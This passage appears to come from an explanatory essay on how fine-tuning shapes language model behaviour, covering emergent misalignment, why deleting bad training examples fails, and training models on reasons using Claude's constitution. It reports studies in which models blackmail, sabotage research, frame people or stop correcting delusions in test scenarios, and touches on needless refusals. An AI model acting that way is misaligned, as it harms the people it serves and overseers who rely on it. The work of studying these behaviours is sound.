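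*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the effect as erosion of earlier safety alignment. Hunter and colleagues also found that some changes appeared whichever trait they targeted, and these moved Qwen3.5-9B back toward its base version. So narrow training may weaken earlier instruction and safety training in general, as well as making a particular character more likely. Graham and colleagues say that the political shifts they found differ in kind from forgetting. That seems correct, since a model that moves to the right hasn't forgotten what left-wing views are. It is less clear whether the model that stopped correcting delusions could still recognize them, because the test measured only what it told users.

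### Why removing bad examples often fails

If training examples can spread bad behavior, one remedy is to find the bad ones and delete them. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* gives reason to think this might work for Gemini models. The researchers took two Gemini models that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning that production models also receive. Their results closely matched the production models' on tests that included ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless prompts and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers limit this conclusion to Gemini and say it may not hold for future versions.

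Deleting examples worked surprisingly badly, however. Google DeepMind's June 2026 follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, examined three odd behaviors in Gemini: it sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. The confusion about dates and the blackmail both appeared when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's original training data, which other models had written.

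The team then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the other models' answers removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Gemini's answers to those small groups of prompts were also enough to bring each behavior back when all the other answers came from Olmo's data.

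The researchers aren't sure why. The remaining Gemini answers may contain mild forms of the behavior that filters miss, or the model may infer a whole character from them and reproduce traits that none of them shows. In either case, deleting an example leaves the model to rely on the rest of its training in that situation, while replacing it demonstrates different behavior. The harmless counterparts of political requests probably helped for the same reason.

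Replacing answers doesn't always work. Gemini's distress depended more on which prompts were in the training set than on which model had written the answers.

The blackmail test also shows why researchers need to separate recognition from action. Olmo almost never blackmailed anyone, but it also hardly ever recognized the opportunity. Gemini trained on Olmo's data recognized the opportunity only slightly less often than the other trained versions did, but was the least likely to act on it when it did. That model therefore changed mostly in how it acted.

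### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Developers can also give a model more than examples of correct behavior. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes in detail the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic said the document plays a crucial role in their training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, described this as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list of principles.

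Explanations might help by eliminating some of the rules that fit the examples. If the forum's assistant refuses to write the message about the lock, the refusal alone fits a rule against mentioning locks. If the assistant adds that the message would make the neighbor afraid of a break-in, that rule becomes much less plausible.

Anthropic published an experimental comparison in May. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models in fictional situations where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data:

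| Added training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar situations in which the AI acts correctly | 15% |
| Similar situations in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| The same kind of data, almost three times as much | 1% |
| Reasoned advice to users who face dilemmas, a tenth as much | 1% |

The second row shows learning that is too narrow. Training on thousands of correct actions in nearly identical situations removed only about a third of the misaligned actions. The last row is more surprising, because in that dataset the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training the model to judge a situation evidently changed how it acted when it was in one itself.

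The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons, because the answers may have improved in ways other than their reasoning. To get the better responses, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions about ethics, which they removed before training. For the advice data, they also had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. The datasets were also large, with 3 million to 85 million tokens, so the results don't show that a few hundred explained examples would be enough.

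A low misbehavior score on situations like those in the training data can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in them. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They separately tested the models' recall of the constitution, answers to open-ended questions about values, and behavior in the blackmail scenario. Models that did better on one test usually did better on the others, which is some evidence that the models hadn't just memorized the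 text. Documents worked better for teaching the facts in the constitution than the same material rewritten as conversations, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions.

Knowledge and behavior still didn't match completely. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, as did Claude Opus 4.5. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behavior seems to have been tied to a named character, much as a classifier can tie a concept to the wording of one forum.

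In Hunter and colleagues' study, by contrast, training on 50 demonstrations of an ethical outlook also produced unwanted traits. The two studies differ in model, amount of data and almost everything else, so we can't tell from them whether explanations would have prevented those traits.

### How far the classifier evidence applies

The evidence from classifiers applies most directly to refusals. A chatbot deciding whether to refuse a request is in effect classifying it, so it can make the same mistakes as the forum's classifier. Training on pairs of similar cases with different correct answers helps in both settings, and so does keeping the model's output close to the starting model's on harmless requests.

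Classifiers are a poor guide to how training changes a model's character. A model trained to label threats as harassment learns little about how an assistant should behave, since a kind moderator and a cruel one could give the same label. A model trained to write threats, or to hide flaws in a user's program, sees examples of an assistant doing harm. The closest equivalent to emergent misalignment in classifiers is overflowing, where the trained model applies a broader rule than the prompt states, but overflowing is much milder.

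Erosion is also harder to define for values, because measuring it requires correct answers. The forum can decide whether a message counts as a threat, but there is no agreed answer to how left-wing a chatbot should be, or to many moral dilemmas. If fine-tuning changes how a model answers such questions, developers can call the change a loss only if they specified beforehand which answers they wanted to keep.

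The starting model is a more complicated baseline when fine-tuning targets values than when it trains a classifier. For a classifier, developers can write the intended definition in the prompt and see how well the model applies it. A chatbot's default behavior already reflects earlier value training, so further fine-tuning for any purpose, such as giving business advice, can change values that nobody meant to change.

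A developer can measure these changes by presenting the same situations to the model in different forms, before and after fine-tuning. For the message about the lock, the forum could ask both versions of its assistant whether the message is a threat and what a member who receives it should do, then ask them to write a similar one for a neighbor. If the fine-tuned version still recognizes the threat but agrees to write one, its behavior has changed but its grasp of the concept has probably survived. If it no longer recognizes the threat, the forum has the same problem as with its classifier and can look for the cause in the same way.
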